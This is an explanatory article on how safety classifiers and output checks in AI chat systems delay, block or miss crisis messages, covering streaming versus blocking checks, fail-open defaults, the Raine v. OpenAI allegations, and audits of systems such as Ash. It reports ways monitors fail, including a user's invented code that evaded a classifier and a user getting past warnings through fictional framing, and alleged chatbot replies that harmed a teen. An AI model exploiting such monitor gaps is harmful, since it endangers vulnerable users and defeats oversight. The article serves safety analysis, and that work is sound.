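# Safety checks that delay or block answers in urgent conversations

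## Where safety checks sit between a message and its answer

AI chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run safety checks on their conversations. A safety check is software, usually a small separate AI model, that looks for signs of danger in a person's message or in the answer the system is about to give. If it finds any, the system may withhold the answer, pass the conversation to a different model, show a helpline number or alert a member of staff. Developers add these checks mainly to keep harmful text from reaching people. But people also use chat systems in emergencies, and the checks can hold back answers they urgently need.

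Engineering details that users never see determine how serious this problem is. Suppose someone types, "I took all my pills an hour ago, what happens now?" A good answer would briefly tell them to call emergency services or a poison centre now, without waiting to feel ill. Several things have to happen before any answer appears on the screen.

### The path of one message

The first step is an *input check*, which examines what the person wrote, usually with a *classifier*, a model that sorts text into categories such as "safe" and "self-harm risk". OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, offers developers a free classifier. Its categories include "self-harm/intent", for text whose speaker is engaging in self-harm or intends to. The example message is a borderline case because it is in the past tense, contains no word like "suicide", and could come from someone who has taken their normal morning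 tablets and wonders when they will start to work.

A classifier makes a *miss* when it passes a dangerous message as safe, and raises a *false alarm* when it flags a harmless one. Researchers usually report *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous cases a check catches, and *specificity*, the share of harmless cases it lets through. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a system that tries to keep both high with a *cascade*, in which a quick check screens everything and a slower, more careful one reviews whatever the first flags. The second check is a reasoning model that filters out metaphor, exaggeration and talk of past events with no sign of present risk. On 400 simulated conversations, judged against psychologists' labels, sensitivity was 0.92 and specificity 0.85, so the system missed about 8% of risky conversations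 and flagged about 15% of harmless ones.

Next, some products choose which model will write the answer. ChatGPT does this with a router. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a plan to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it starts to reply, whichever model the person had chosen. OpenAI's reason is that reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later explained in a statement reprinted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog that the router decides message by message and that the switch is temporary. Few people would call this routing a safety check, but it can also delay an answer, because a person in distress may get the model that takes longest to begin.

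The model then writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, one after another. Many chat products use *streaming*, which means they show the text while the model is still writing it. *Latency* is the time between sending a message and seeing a reply, and with streaming it matters whether "a reply" means the first word or the last. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, the chip maker's guide to its own safety toolkit, separates the time to the first token from the time between tokens. The wait between the first word and the last can be long. The test answers timed in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged 160 tokens, which would take eight seconds for a model that writes 20 tokens a second and half a second for one that writes 320. Averages also hide the longest delays. *Tail latency* is the delay in the slowest replies, such as the slowest one in a hundred,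 and the person with the pills could get one of those.

An *output check* examines what the model has written. In *Llama Guard*, which introduced one of the early classifiers for chat systems, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that this is a separate task from checking input, because users, who mostly ask for things, pose different risks from assistants, which mostly supply them. Their self-harm policy also shows how an output check can reject a good answer. When a person expressed an intent to self-harm, the policy counted any reply without links to health resources as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". Taken literally, that rule rejects "call an ambulance now" because it has no link. The policy is three years old, and only 89 of the 13,997 prompts in the Llama Guard dataset concerned self-harm, but the problem remains. OpenAI still warns developers that a refusal or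 other careful response can trigger its moderation classifier because it discusses harmful content.

The system then displays the answer, and most of the later argument depends on how checks are timed around this step. A *blocking check*, also called synchronous or inline, must finish before the person sees the answer. A *parallel check*, also called asynchronous, runs while the system is writing or showing the answer, so it may act after some of the answer has been shown. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers both for streamed answers. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the synchronous mode holds back each chunk of text until a scan has cleared it, while the asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and cuts off the rest if the scan finds a problem.

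How late the check runs depends on the settings. In the sample configuration for NVIDIA's toolkit, text streams straight to the user and the check begins once 200 tokens have accumulated. An answer of 160 tokens, the average in the SentGuard tests, would be fully on the screen before the check began. Yu and colleagues designed their system to avoid this. It holds the answer back by one sentence and checks that sentence while the model writes the next. This is still a blocking check by the definition above, since nothing unchecked reaches the person, but the person waits for one sentence instead of the whole answer.

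The final check may be a *human-review gate*, where a trained person must decide whether an answer, alert or referral goes out. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes one in an optional feature for adults. The user names a friend or relative, who must accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. Trained reviewers may then read the conversation, and if they think the situation may be serious, the contact receives a brief message with no transcript. This review delays the notification but not ChatGPT's answer to "what happens now?"

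Software agents, which act as well as talk, can have a stricter kind of check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a program that stops before a sensitive step, such as cancelling a customer's order, until someone approves or rejects it. The developer can save the paused program and resume it when the decision arrives. This works well for an order, but a conversation about an overdose can't wait for approval.

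### What the defaults do

Much of this path depends on settings that a developer may never change, so the defaults matter. OpenAI's Guardrails library, a package that developers wrap around a language model, has two modes, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the choice between them as a tradeoff between safety and speed. By default, every check finishes before the person sees any output. In streaming mode, the input checks still run first, but the person then sees the answer as the model writes it, while the output checks are running. The stated risk is that forbidden content "may briefly appear" before a check catches it.

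OpenAI recommends the default for "high-assurance, compliance-critical scenarios" and streaming for "low-risk, latency-sensitive applications". The example message fits neither description because it is both high-risk and latency-sensitive, so a developer would have to choose which part of the advice to follow.

OpenAI's *Quickstart* divides the library's checks into three stages: preflight checks run before the model starts, input checks run in parallel with the model, and output checks run on what the model has produced. In the default mode, nothing reaches the person until the input checks finish, so these checks block the person even though they run in parallel with the model. "Parallel" is ambiguous in the same way in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, where input checks start alongside the model unless the developer changes the setting. This saves time without showing anyone an unchecked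 answer. From here on, a check counts as blocking or parallel according to what the person has to wait for.

How the library handles the message about the pills depends first on whether it checks for self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the library's page on its moderation check, the check covers every category, including expressed intent to self-harm, unless the developer names specific ones. The sample configuration in the Quickstart names only hate and violence. If a developer copied it unchanged, the check would ignore self-harm and the message would pass without a flag.

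If the check instead covers everything and flags the message, it triggers what OpenAI's *Tripwires* calls a tripwire. By default, a tripwire blocks the message by raising an error, and the person sees whatever text the developer wrote for that event, which in the Quickstart's sample code is "Message blocked by guardrails". The same code leaves blocked messages out of the conversation history so that offending text isn't sent back to the model on every later turn. This is sensible for abusive messages, but if the person with the pills tried again ("hello? please help"), the model would have no record of the first attempt.

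A developer can suppress the tripwire, read the flag and respond more gently. By default, though, the library's check blocks automatically based on scores from OpenAI's moderation classifier, even though OpenAI's own guide to the classifier advises developers to treat those scores as signals.

Checks can also crash or run out of time. A system that *fails open* then lets the answer through, and one that *fails closed* withholds it. The Guardrails library fails open by default when a check cannot run, which it calls "Fail-Safe Mode", but a stricter setting raises an error instead. Similarly, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter for Microsoft-hosted models is down or too slow, the request still completes unfiltered, with an error notice in the data that developers can check. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI instead tells developers to fail closed when a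 review times out.

By default, the library makes everyone wait for the checks, but if the checks stop working, it goes ahead without them. For someone who has taken an overdose, failing open means getting an unchecked answer, while failing closed means getting no answer. Which is worse depends on how good the model's unchecked answers are, and their quality has changed a lot since developers first wrote these filters.

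### Four kinds of waiting

People who argue about delay in crisis conversations often mean different delays, and the longest is many thousands of times as long as the shortest.

A classifier takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. In one test of *ADTGuard* (2026), which checks streamed answers, the time to the first token rose from about 104 to 127 milliseconds, a difference no reader would notice. A cascade with a reasoning model in its second stage can take much longer.

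Crisis lines have queues, where people wait from seconds to minutes. The key measure is the *abandonment rate*, the share of people who hang up or leave before anyone answers. This wait happens outside the chat system, but the system can cause it by withholding an answer and showing a helpline number instead. Doing so avoids a risky reply, but it sends the person to a queue whose length the system probably has no data on.

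Human review can take hours. A trained person reviews every notification to a trusted contact, and OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour. In the example, the person took the pills an hour ago, so a review that barely met this target would bring the total to about two hours. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

*Detection lag* is the number of conversational turns between the first sign of risk and the check flagging it. Its length in seconds varies because a turn lasts as long as the person takes to type, and a faster classifier does not shorten it. In the study by Areias and colleagues, psychologists marked 264 of the simulated conversations as risky. The system first flagged risk at the same turn as the psychologists in 55.3% of these, one turn later in 14.0%, and two or more turns later in 20.8%. Some of that lag reflects disagreement about when risk begins. When at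 least two psychologists judged a conversation unsafe, they placed the onset more than one turn apart about a quarter of the time.

The lag can be much longer when people disclose slowly. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test built on Chinese group chats, showed models only the first 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of each conversation. Suicide attempts, the most urgent category, were hard to recognise until most of the chat was visible. Group chats differ from a private exchange with an AI system, which has only one person to keep track of. The message about the pills also discloses nearly everything in its first clause, but someone who works up to the same sentence over twenty messages may pass twenty checks that run without delay and find nothing to act on.

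### Delays, blocks and banners

A delay ends by itself, but after a block the person must rephrase, go elsewhere or give up. On Microsoft's service, a prompt that triggers the filter returns an error instead of an answer, and the documentation advises developers to modify the prompt and try again. A developer has time to do that, whereas a frightened person asking for help has to guess why the message was blocked.

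*Friction* is the broader term for any extra step, wait, warning or refusal between a person and the help they asked for. Some friction is mild. On Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, a classifier checks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide. When it detects either, a banner appears with ways to reach a trained person. The system of Areias and colleagues is even milder for the user. Once it confirms a risk, it gives the answering model a crisis protocol to follow, so the user still gets an answer, though a different one. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* lists other mild measures that OpenAI has used in ChatGPT, including wider access to hotlines and reminders to take a break.

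What a check does when it triggers matters at least as much as how accurate it is. A false alarm that puts a banner above a novelist's draft is a brief distraction, but one that triggers a block leaves the novelist without an answer. Even when the alarm is correct, a block may deny a person in danger the only help they asked for. A banner can also point to the wrong help. For medical emergencies and active injuries, Anthropic directs people to emergency services instead of the helplines in its banner, and the person in the example needs emergency services.

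The central difficulty is that "What happens now?" might be a plea for rescue from someone who regrets what they did, or a request for information from someone who wants to know whether the dose was enough. Delay makes an answer that urges the person to call an ambulance less useful. It also reduces the harm from an answer that helps them judge how lethal the dose was, or wrongly reassures them that they can wait, and blocking that answer prevents the harm entirely. Delay can therefore hurt or protect the same person, depending on the answer, and the person quite possibly wants both answers at once.

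An input check examines only the message, and the same message can lead to a good answer or a bad one, so blocking it blocks both. An output check can distinguish between the two answers, but only after the model has written enough to judge. Until then, the person is either waiting for the answer or already reading it.

People disagree about when the checks should run. Some would *check first* and show the person nothing until a check has cleared the answer, arguing that a sentence can't be taken back once someone in crisis has read it. Others would *answer first*, showing the answer as the model writes it and running the checks alongside, because they consider silence in an emergency harmful too. A third group would *match the check to the risk*, using light checks for most messages and slower ones only where a wrong answer could do serious damage. The system would then have to identify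 those high-risk messages early.

The three positions differ partly over which harms matter most, but much of the disagreement is about facts. If a blocking check adds only a tenth of a second even in the slowest cases, speed is little reason to prefer answer-first, and the case for it must rest on wrongful blocks. If the slowest checks take ten seconds or more, the delay matters only if the emergency is urgent enough for ten seconds to count, or if people leave when nothing appears. Crisis lines have long experience with callers who wait and callers who give up, though a caller on hold may not behave like someone watching an empty chat window. It also matters what people do after a refusal or a bare hotline number, and whether a trained reviewer can decide soon enough to affect the outcome.

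## The case for checking an answer before anyone sees it

Supporters of checking first argue that a parallel check can remove harmful advice from the screen, but the person may have already read it. That advice can be as short as "you'll be fine, sleep it off".

Most software faults leave time for a repair, but a person in a suicidal crisis may act on one reply within minutes, and death is permanent. These crises often pass, so an answer that gives someone faster access to a method can lead to a death that a delay might have prevented.

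The argument has a simple arithmetic form. Let p be the chance that an unchecked answer would be harmful, and H the harm it would do. The check catches a share s of harmful answers and shows a fixed reply instead, which does some smaller harm R. It also blocks a share f of good answers, at a cost B each time, and everyone pays a cost W for waiting. Checking first is better when

p × s × (H − R) > W + (1 − p) × f × B

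If H is a death and every term on the right side of the formula is an inconvenience, the check is worth having even when p is tiny. Monitoring that never interrupts anything isn't in the formula because it prevents no harm in the monitored conversation.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The main example of such monitoring comes from allegations in a lawsuit that has not yet gone to trial. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, dated October 2025, their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in real time. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The weekly count of flagged messages allegedly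 rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025.

Fortune (2025) also reported the figure of 377. Neither account makes clear how many of these messages Adam wrote and how many ChatGPT wrote. This matters because an input check could have stopped only Adam's messages, and an output check only ChatGPT's.

According to the lawyers, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books, or to make a picture of a famous person when Adam asked for one. The comparison is loose because the lawyers themselves attribute some refusals to the model's training, which is different from a separate check that blocks the model's answers. But it does support their narrower point that OpenAI could make ChatGPT decline firmly when it wanted to.

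They also allege that OpenAI loosened the model's rules. By their account, ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when it launched in 2022, but in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, they say, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. Whatever the motive, this part of the complaint supports the case for checking answers first. A developer can rewrite a model's instructions in an afternoon, and two instructions can conflict, so a separate check that does not depend on them makes sense.

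The Raines want a court to order OpenAI to automatically end conversations about self-harm or suicide methods, and to build in refusals that users cannot get around. They also want the company to notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts and to submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that in a November 2025 court filing, the company called the death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said that Adam had described risk factors from years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as building a fictional character.

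The litigation has since grown. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' suit. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families still waiting to learn whether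 the company can be held legally responsible.

If the figures are right, a blocking check that acted only above 90% confidence would have interrupted Adam Raine's conversations 23 times before his death, and one that acted above 50% would have interrupted them 181 times. Nobody can know what he would have done next, but even one interruption might have changed what he read afterwards.

The complaint also contains the best evidence against relying on such a check. The last photograph Adam uploaded showed the means of his suicide, and his parents' lawyers say OpenAI's classifier gave it a self-harm score of 0%. They cite OpenAI documentation that puts its accuracy at up to 99.8%. A blocking check that judged each message separately would have let that photograph through at the most dangerous moment. The lawyers say OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations, and that Adam's history would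 have made the danger obvious. If so, they need a system that keeps track of earlier flags, which is a bigger demand than running the existing check first.

### Two strict designs

Some developers have built systems in which the model never answers certain messages. *ECHO* (Külçe, Esen and colleagues, 2026) describes a health assistant for people with chronic illnesses that can run entirely on the user's own computer. Every message goes through two checks before it reaches the language model.

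ECHO first checks each message against a set of fixed text patterns, which takes less than a millisecond. This check looks for attempts to manipulate the system, requests unrelated to health, and explicit crises, meaning a medication word and a self-harm word close together. If any pattern matches, the system blocks the message without calling the model. If the crisis pattern matches, the person sees their own emergency contacts.

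Messages that match no pattern go to a small classifier, which sorts them into nine kinds of intent and labels each message safe or unsafe. The reply to an unsafe message depends on its intent. For self-harm risk, the system shows emergency contacts with a supportive message, and for acute medical risk, it tells the person to get emergency care immediately. During training, the developers gave extra weight to unsafe messages that the classifier missed.

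Külçe and colleagues concede that keyword rules are easy to evade by rephrasing and raise many false alarms on clinical terms. They still use the rules for unambiguous signals, where they consider a neural network's delay unacceptable. They also judged that a large safety model like Llama Guard would take too many resources to run before every answer. Their design has the advantage of speed. A full turn with the language model took 4.8 to 8.8 seconds in their tests, so a person who triggers a crisis rule should get a reply sooner than someone who asks about their appointments.

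The classifier caught 90.6% of the unsafe queries and passed 87.0% of the safe ones in a test on 508 Turkish health queries it had not seen in training. The overall accuracy implies that about half the queries were unsafe, so it missed roughly 24 unsafe queries and blocked roughly 33 safe ones. The misses tended to be medically serious questions in routine wording. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the pattern rules, and according to the paper, the crisis vocabulary still needs testing against deliberate rephrasing. The study did not examine whether people who saw the emergency contacts called anyone.

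The message "I took all my pills an hour ago, what happens now?" shows how narrow the rules are. It contains a medication word but no obvious self-harm word, so it would probably go on to the classifier. If the classifier recognised an acute medical risk, the person would get the right instruction. If it classified the message as an ordinary medication question, the model would answer, and the person would get the right instruction only if the model gave it. A suicidal message that mentions no drug also falls outside the crisis rule as the authors describe it.

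Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng (2026) describe in *Copewell* how their own commercial wellness app applies the same idea to the reply. Several AI agents share the conversation according to the user's mood, and another agent, the Ethics Supervisor, monitors them all. When it detects signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, it overrides the others and delivers a crisis reply that the language model does not compose freely. The reply must acknowledge the person's feelings and give crisis services for their country. The system also tags the event for safety tracking.

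The authors give two reasons for this. They want predictable wording when consistency is a safety requirement, even if the conversation becomes less fluent. They also want people to feel heard before the app refers them elsewhere, and the mental health practitioners they consulted agreed with this. More generally, they argue that a system that checks for violations only after generating a response gives much weaker protection than one with oversight built into the exchange.

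The evidence for Copewell is thin. The company ran 50 test cases of its own, 30 about crises and the rest about medical advice. It reports that the system caught all 30 crisis cases, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. It also reports that every escalation was appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with the authors' statement that the system tended to treat angry exaggeration as a crisis, because the testers had included such exaggeration in the crisis cases to provoke false alarms.

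The system's second weak category was follow-up after a crisis, where it scored 72%. It kept offering conversation when it should have pushed harder for a visit to the emergency room, the mistake that would matter most to the person with the pills. Ten outside users tried the early version and gave general feedback. The authors describe their work as a design study with no test of outcomes, and they don't report how long the supervisor takes to act.

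### What the law requires

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it bars operators from running a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but they do not have to report how long users waited for them.

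A supporter of checking first could argue that "preventing" has to happen before display, because deleting a sentence after someone has read it prevents very little. That seems a fair reading of the law's aim, but the law requires a protocol without specifying how to build it. It doesn't mention a check before display or set a deadline for the referral. An operator could plausibly comply by training the model well and showing a helpline banner beside its answer.

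New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is even looser than California's. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal expressions, and to refer users to crisis services when they detect them. The only time interval either state sets within a conversation is three hours, for reminders that the user is talking to a machine. California requires those reminders only for users the operator knows are minors.

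Illinois comes closest to requiring answers to be checked before release, but its rule covers a different activity. Since August 2025, the state has barred licensed therapists from letting AI produce treatment recommendations without their review and approval. Requiring human review would be unworkable for a chat at three in the morning.

The Raines are therefore asking a court for more than these statutes demand. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not and that the chatbot assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. A ruling in any of these cases could push developers towards checks that block answers, even if no legislature mentions such checks.

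### Accuracy, fixed replies and waiting

The case for checking an answer first assumes that the check is reasonably accurate. Its defenders make a good point that when the check misses a bad answer, the person would have seen the same answer without the check. This holds as long as developers don't relax other safeguards because the check exists.

False alarms are harder to dismiss. ECHO's rates offer a rough guide, although they describe questions, not answers, and the estimates here ignore any harm from the wait or the fixed reply. If a wrongful block does a tenth as much harm as a harmful answer, checking first prevents more harm than it causes once about 1.4% of answers would be harmful. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is about 12.5%. The case for a blocking check therefore depends heavily on how the model behaves without one. It looks strong for the GPT-4o that the Raines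 describe, and much weaker for a model that almost always tells someone who has taken an overdose to call an ambulance.

Blocking an answer could do as much harm as giving a harmful one, because failing to get help can also be irreversible. Defenders of checking reply that a blocked person can still phone someone, whereas a harmful answer steers them towards danger. That is true for many people, but someone who asks a chatbot about an overdose may be doing so because they can't face a phone call. For them, the block may remove the only source of help they were willing to use.

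Clinicians can review every word of a fixed reply in advance, and no user can manipulate a template into giving bad advice. Yet Adam Raine died even though, according to OpenAI's defence, ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Defenders of fixed replies can answer that, if the complaint is accurate, those referrals came alongside dangerous replies, and a blocking check would have left only the referrals. This is a fair distinction, but it shows only that the template is better than the harmful text, not that it is good enough for someone who needs a specific instruction. Generic referrals also have drawbacks.

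The wording of the template also matters. When the user's country is unknown, Copewell asks for it before giving any resources, which adds a turn to an emergency. The automatic termination that the Raines request could be worse. If applied literally to the message about the pills, it might end the conversation just after the person disclosed an overdose. A better version of the strict view would withhold the generated answer, keep the conversation open, and send a fixed reply that starts with the emergency number.

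Defenders can point out that a one-millisecond delay harms nobody and that checking one sentence at a time adds little more. However, ECHO's millisecond figure covers only its pattern rules, and the careful checks that would catch indirect messages are slower. A system that fails closed would also leave the person with nothing whenever a check hangs. It could avoid this by showing the fixed emergency reply whenever a check times out, so the person would see neither an unchecked answer nor an empty screen.

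## The case for answering at once and checking alongside

A chatbot for people in distress has to respond well when someone mentions suicide, whatever other software is used with it. People who favour answering first argue that the conversational model is the main safeguard, because it can use the whole conversation and give a specific instruction, whereas a classifier can only flag or pass a message. They therefore think the model should answer without waiting. A separate monitor should run alongside it, adding help such as a helpline banner and catching cases the model handles badly.

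Answering at once and checking alongside removes W, the harm from waiting, from the formula for checking first. It also makes f × B, the harm from wrongful blocks, very small, since a false alarm only adds an unneeded banner and leaves the answer in place. But it allows harm that a blocking check would have prevented. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the model's unchecked answers are rarely harmful.

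A parallel monitor also has more time to work. A blocking check that takes two seconds makes everyone wait two seconds, so developers have a reason to keep it small. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking avatar for supervised psychotherapy that analyses each statement while it answers. The analysis, which includes a safety check, took 1.93 seconds on average and did not delay the answers, but its results reach the conversational model one turn late.

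Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, give two more reasons for a separate monitor. Users can persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, so the model shouldn't be the only check on its behaviour. Strict filters can also make a model useless as a counsellor, for example when someone tries to talk through their hopelessness and gets a list of resources. The model can keep talking if the monitor is outside the conversation.

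### How Ash works

The best-documented system of this kind is Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design.

The conversational model writes the answer to each message. Slingshot AI trained this model on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed, then refined it with experts' annotations. The training covers suicide risk and *non-suicidal self-injury*, which is self-harm without the intent to die. When the risk is high enough, the model should refer the person to a crisis service such as 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

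Meanwhile, a fast classifier scans what the person wrote. Its developers tuned it for high recall (sensitivity), so it flags messages readily. A slower language model then checks each flag to filter out false alarms. If that model confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and direct routes to human support. Ash also enters a "risk mitigation mode" for up to five turns, or until the session ends, when the system monitors the model's answers more closely.

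The classifier and verifier form a cascade that runs alongside the answer, so someone who wrote "I took all my pills an hour ago, what happens now?" would get the model's reply as fast as the model could write it. The banner would follow if the verifier confirmed the risk.

The cascade has no access to the model's answers or internal state, so if the model misreads someone, it can't pass the error on to the cascade. But this also means that the cascade can't check what Ash tells people until risk mitigation mode begins. If Ash's first reply were "sleep it off", the cascade could not catch the mistake, even late, and could only put a helpline number next to the reply.

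An earlier version of Ash ran a similar two-stage check on both the users' messages and the model's, and could replace a message before delivering it. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot of that version with 305 adults from May to September 2025. Stamatis and colleagues describe no such step, but half of the conversations they audited also date from September 2025. A blocking check may therefore have protected some of the people in their audit, which is now used as evidence for doing without one.

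### The audit of 20,000 conversations

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 Ash conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model judge assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the judge flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled disagreements. The psychologists decided whether the risk was real and whether Ash's model had offered crisis resources without prompting from the classifier.

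| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's flags needed for review, out of four | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations with enough flags | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

The psychologists confirmed 80 risk conversations that the classifier had missed, and the model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. In one conversation, a user had invented a code of shapes, symbols and colours for self-harm and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed the messages, but the model decoded them and gave crisis resources.

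All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" as the session ended. Another promised to reach out to a person but received no hotline number until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut themselves but didn't mention any resources, though it had mentioned them a week earlier and did again three days later. That user later reported that the urge had gone away, so a missing hotline number doesn't always lead to a bad outcome.

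The headline failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations with enough flags. This makes the model look better than it should, because the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk and 456 in which the classifier had triggered the safety system whatever the model did. If the model is the main safeguard, the relevant figure is 3 of the remaining 80, or 3.75%, and with so few cases the true rate could be around 10%. That is still a good record on conversations the classifier had missed.

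The judge could have missed cases too, so clinicians also read 600 random conversations from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's verdicts. They found risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, and the model had given crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five of the other 594, for a specificity of 99.2%. Its sensitivity was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

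Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in this sample, and calculate that at most about 0.5% of all conversations contain a risk that gets no crisis resources. They use the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of cases to get a 95% upper bound. Only 1% of conversations contained any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that about half the people at risk got no crisis resources. The 77 successes in 80 suggest that the real figure is much lower, and after adjusting for what the judge may have missed, Stamatis and colleagues estimate between 3 and 5.5 failures in the whole 20,000. But the random sample is too small to establish this by itself.

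Ash's classifier does worse on these numbers. Even if all 456 detections were correct, it missed 80 of 536 risk conversations, or 15%. If the 1% risk rate from the random sample holds, only about 200 of the 20,000 conversations contained risk, and the classifier missed roughly 40% of them.

The best argument for independent layers is that few risk conversations get past both. If a classifier misses 15% of risk conversations and the model fails in 3.75% of those, only about 0.6% get no crisis resources from either. The 3.75% comes from conversations the classifier missed, so multiplying the rates already accounts for messages obscure enough to defeat both layers.

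However, the psychologists in the main audit read conversations that the classifier had missed to check whether the model had responded well. They did not read the 456 that the classifier caught, so nobody knows how often the banner made up for a failure by the model. The data are better evidence that the model is the main safeguard than that the monitor adds much to it.

The review rule changed between the batches because the September rule produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. Raising the threshold probably let few failures through. None of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags was a failure, so the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.94%, and all three known failures had at least three flags. Still, 276 reviews from a sample of 10,000 conversations were already too many, which is a problem for a design that relies on finding mistakes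 afterwards.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it. Users who opted in may differ from other users in how distressed they are or how much they trust the app. The study did not measure how long people waited for an answer or a banner, or what happened to them afterwards. Few of them were probably in the position of the person with the pills, because Ash's FAQ, reproduced in a document on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, tells people in an emergency to contact 988 or a local service.

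Insel, a psychiatrist who once directed the US National Institute of Mental Health, found the audit reassuring in *Chatbot Safety*. But Insel also warned that nobody knows whether the judge missed episodes of self-harm or suicide, and that there is little data showing that displaying 988 helps. Insel's doubts carry more weight than the praise because Insel sits on the company's advisory board, according to Pulse 2.0's *Slingshot Reveals $93 Million In Funding And Launches Ash*.

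### Showing help before anyone is sure

An unnecessary banner does little harm, so a system can show one on weak evidence. Some designs display crisis resources at the first sign of risk and take more intrusive steps, such as closer monitoring or an alert to a member of staff, only if the slower check supports them.

The banner on Claude.ai applies part of this idea. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the person can dismiss it, and it then stays hidden for about two hours. The company would rather offer support needlessly than miss someone who could use it. In its published protocol, Anthropic says the banner should also appear when someone asks how to help another person in distress, and that Claude should stay supportive in the conversation.

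Ash only partly fits this approach because its banner waits for the verifier, though the model's own referral arrives immediately. Slingshot AI could show the banner at the classifier's first flag and let the verifier decide only on risk mitigation mode, so users wouldn't have to wait for the verifier to see the banner. The objection is that false alarms can do harm. In their instructions to the judge, Stamatis and colleagues describe being flagged without cause as "jarring and distressing" and warn that it damages trust.

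A parallel check can also end the conversation, as Mind Companion's does when it detects a crisis. It then shows emergency numbers and locks the person out until a clinician has reviewed the case. The person with the pills might hear the start of an answer and then be unable to ask anything else. Kamber and colleagues tested the quality of the avatar's replies but not its safety monitoring, so we don't know how often it would lock someone out by mistake.

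A crisis banner also helps little if it appears erratically. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on invented patients. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 case descriptions that included suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 runs that described only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, although the danger was the same. It was also less reliable for patients who named a method than for one who had not. OpenAI may have changed the tool since, but a monitor that can fail when normal test results are added is a poor second layer of protection.

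### A harmful sentence the person has already read

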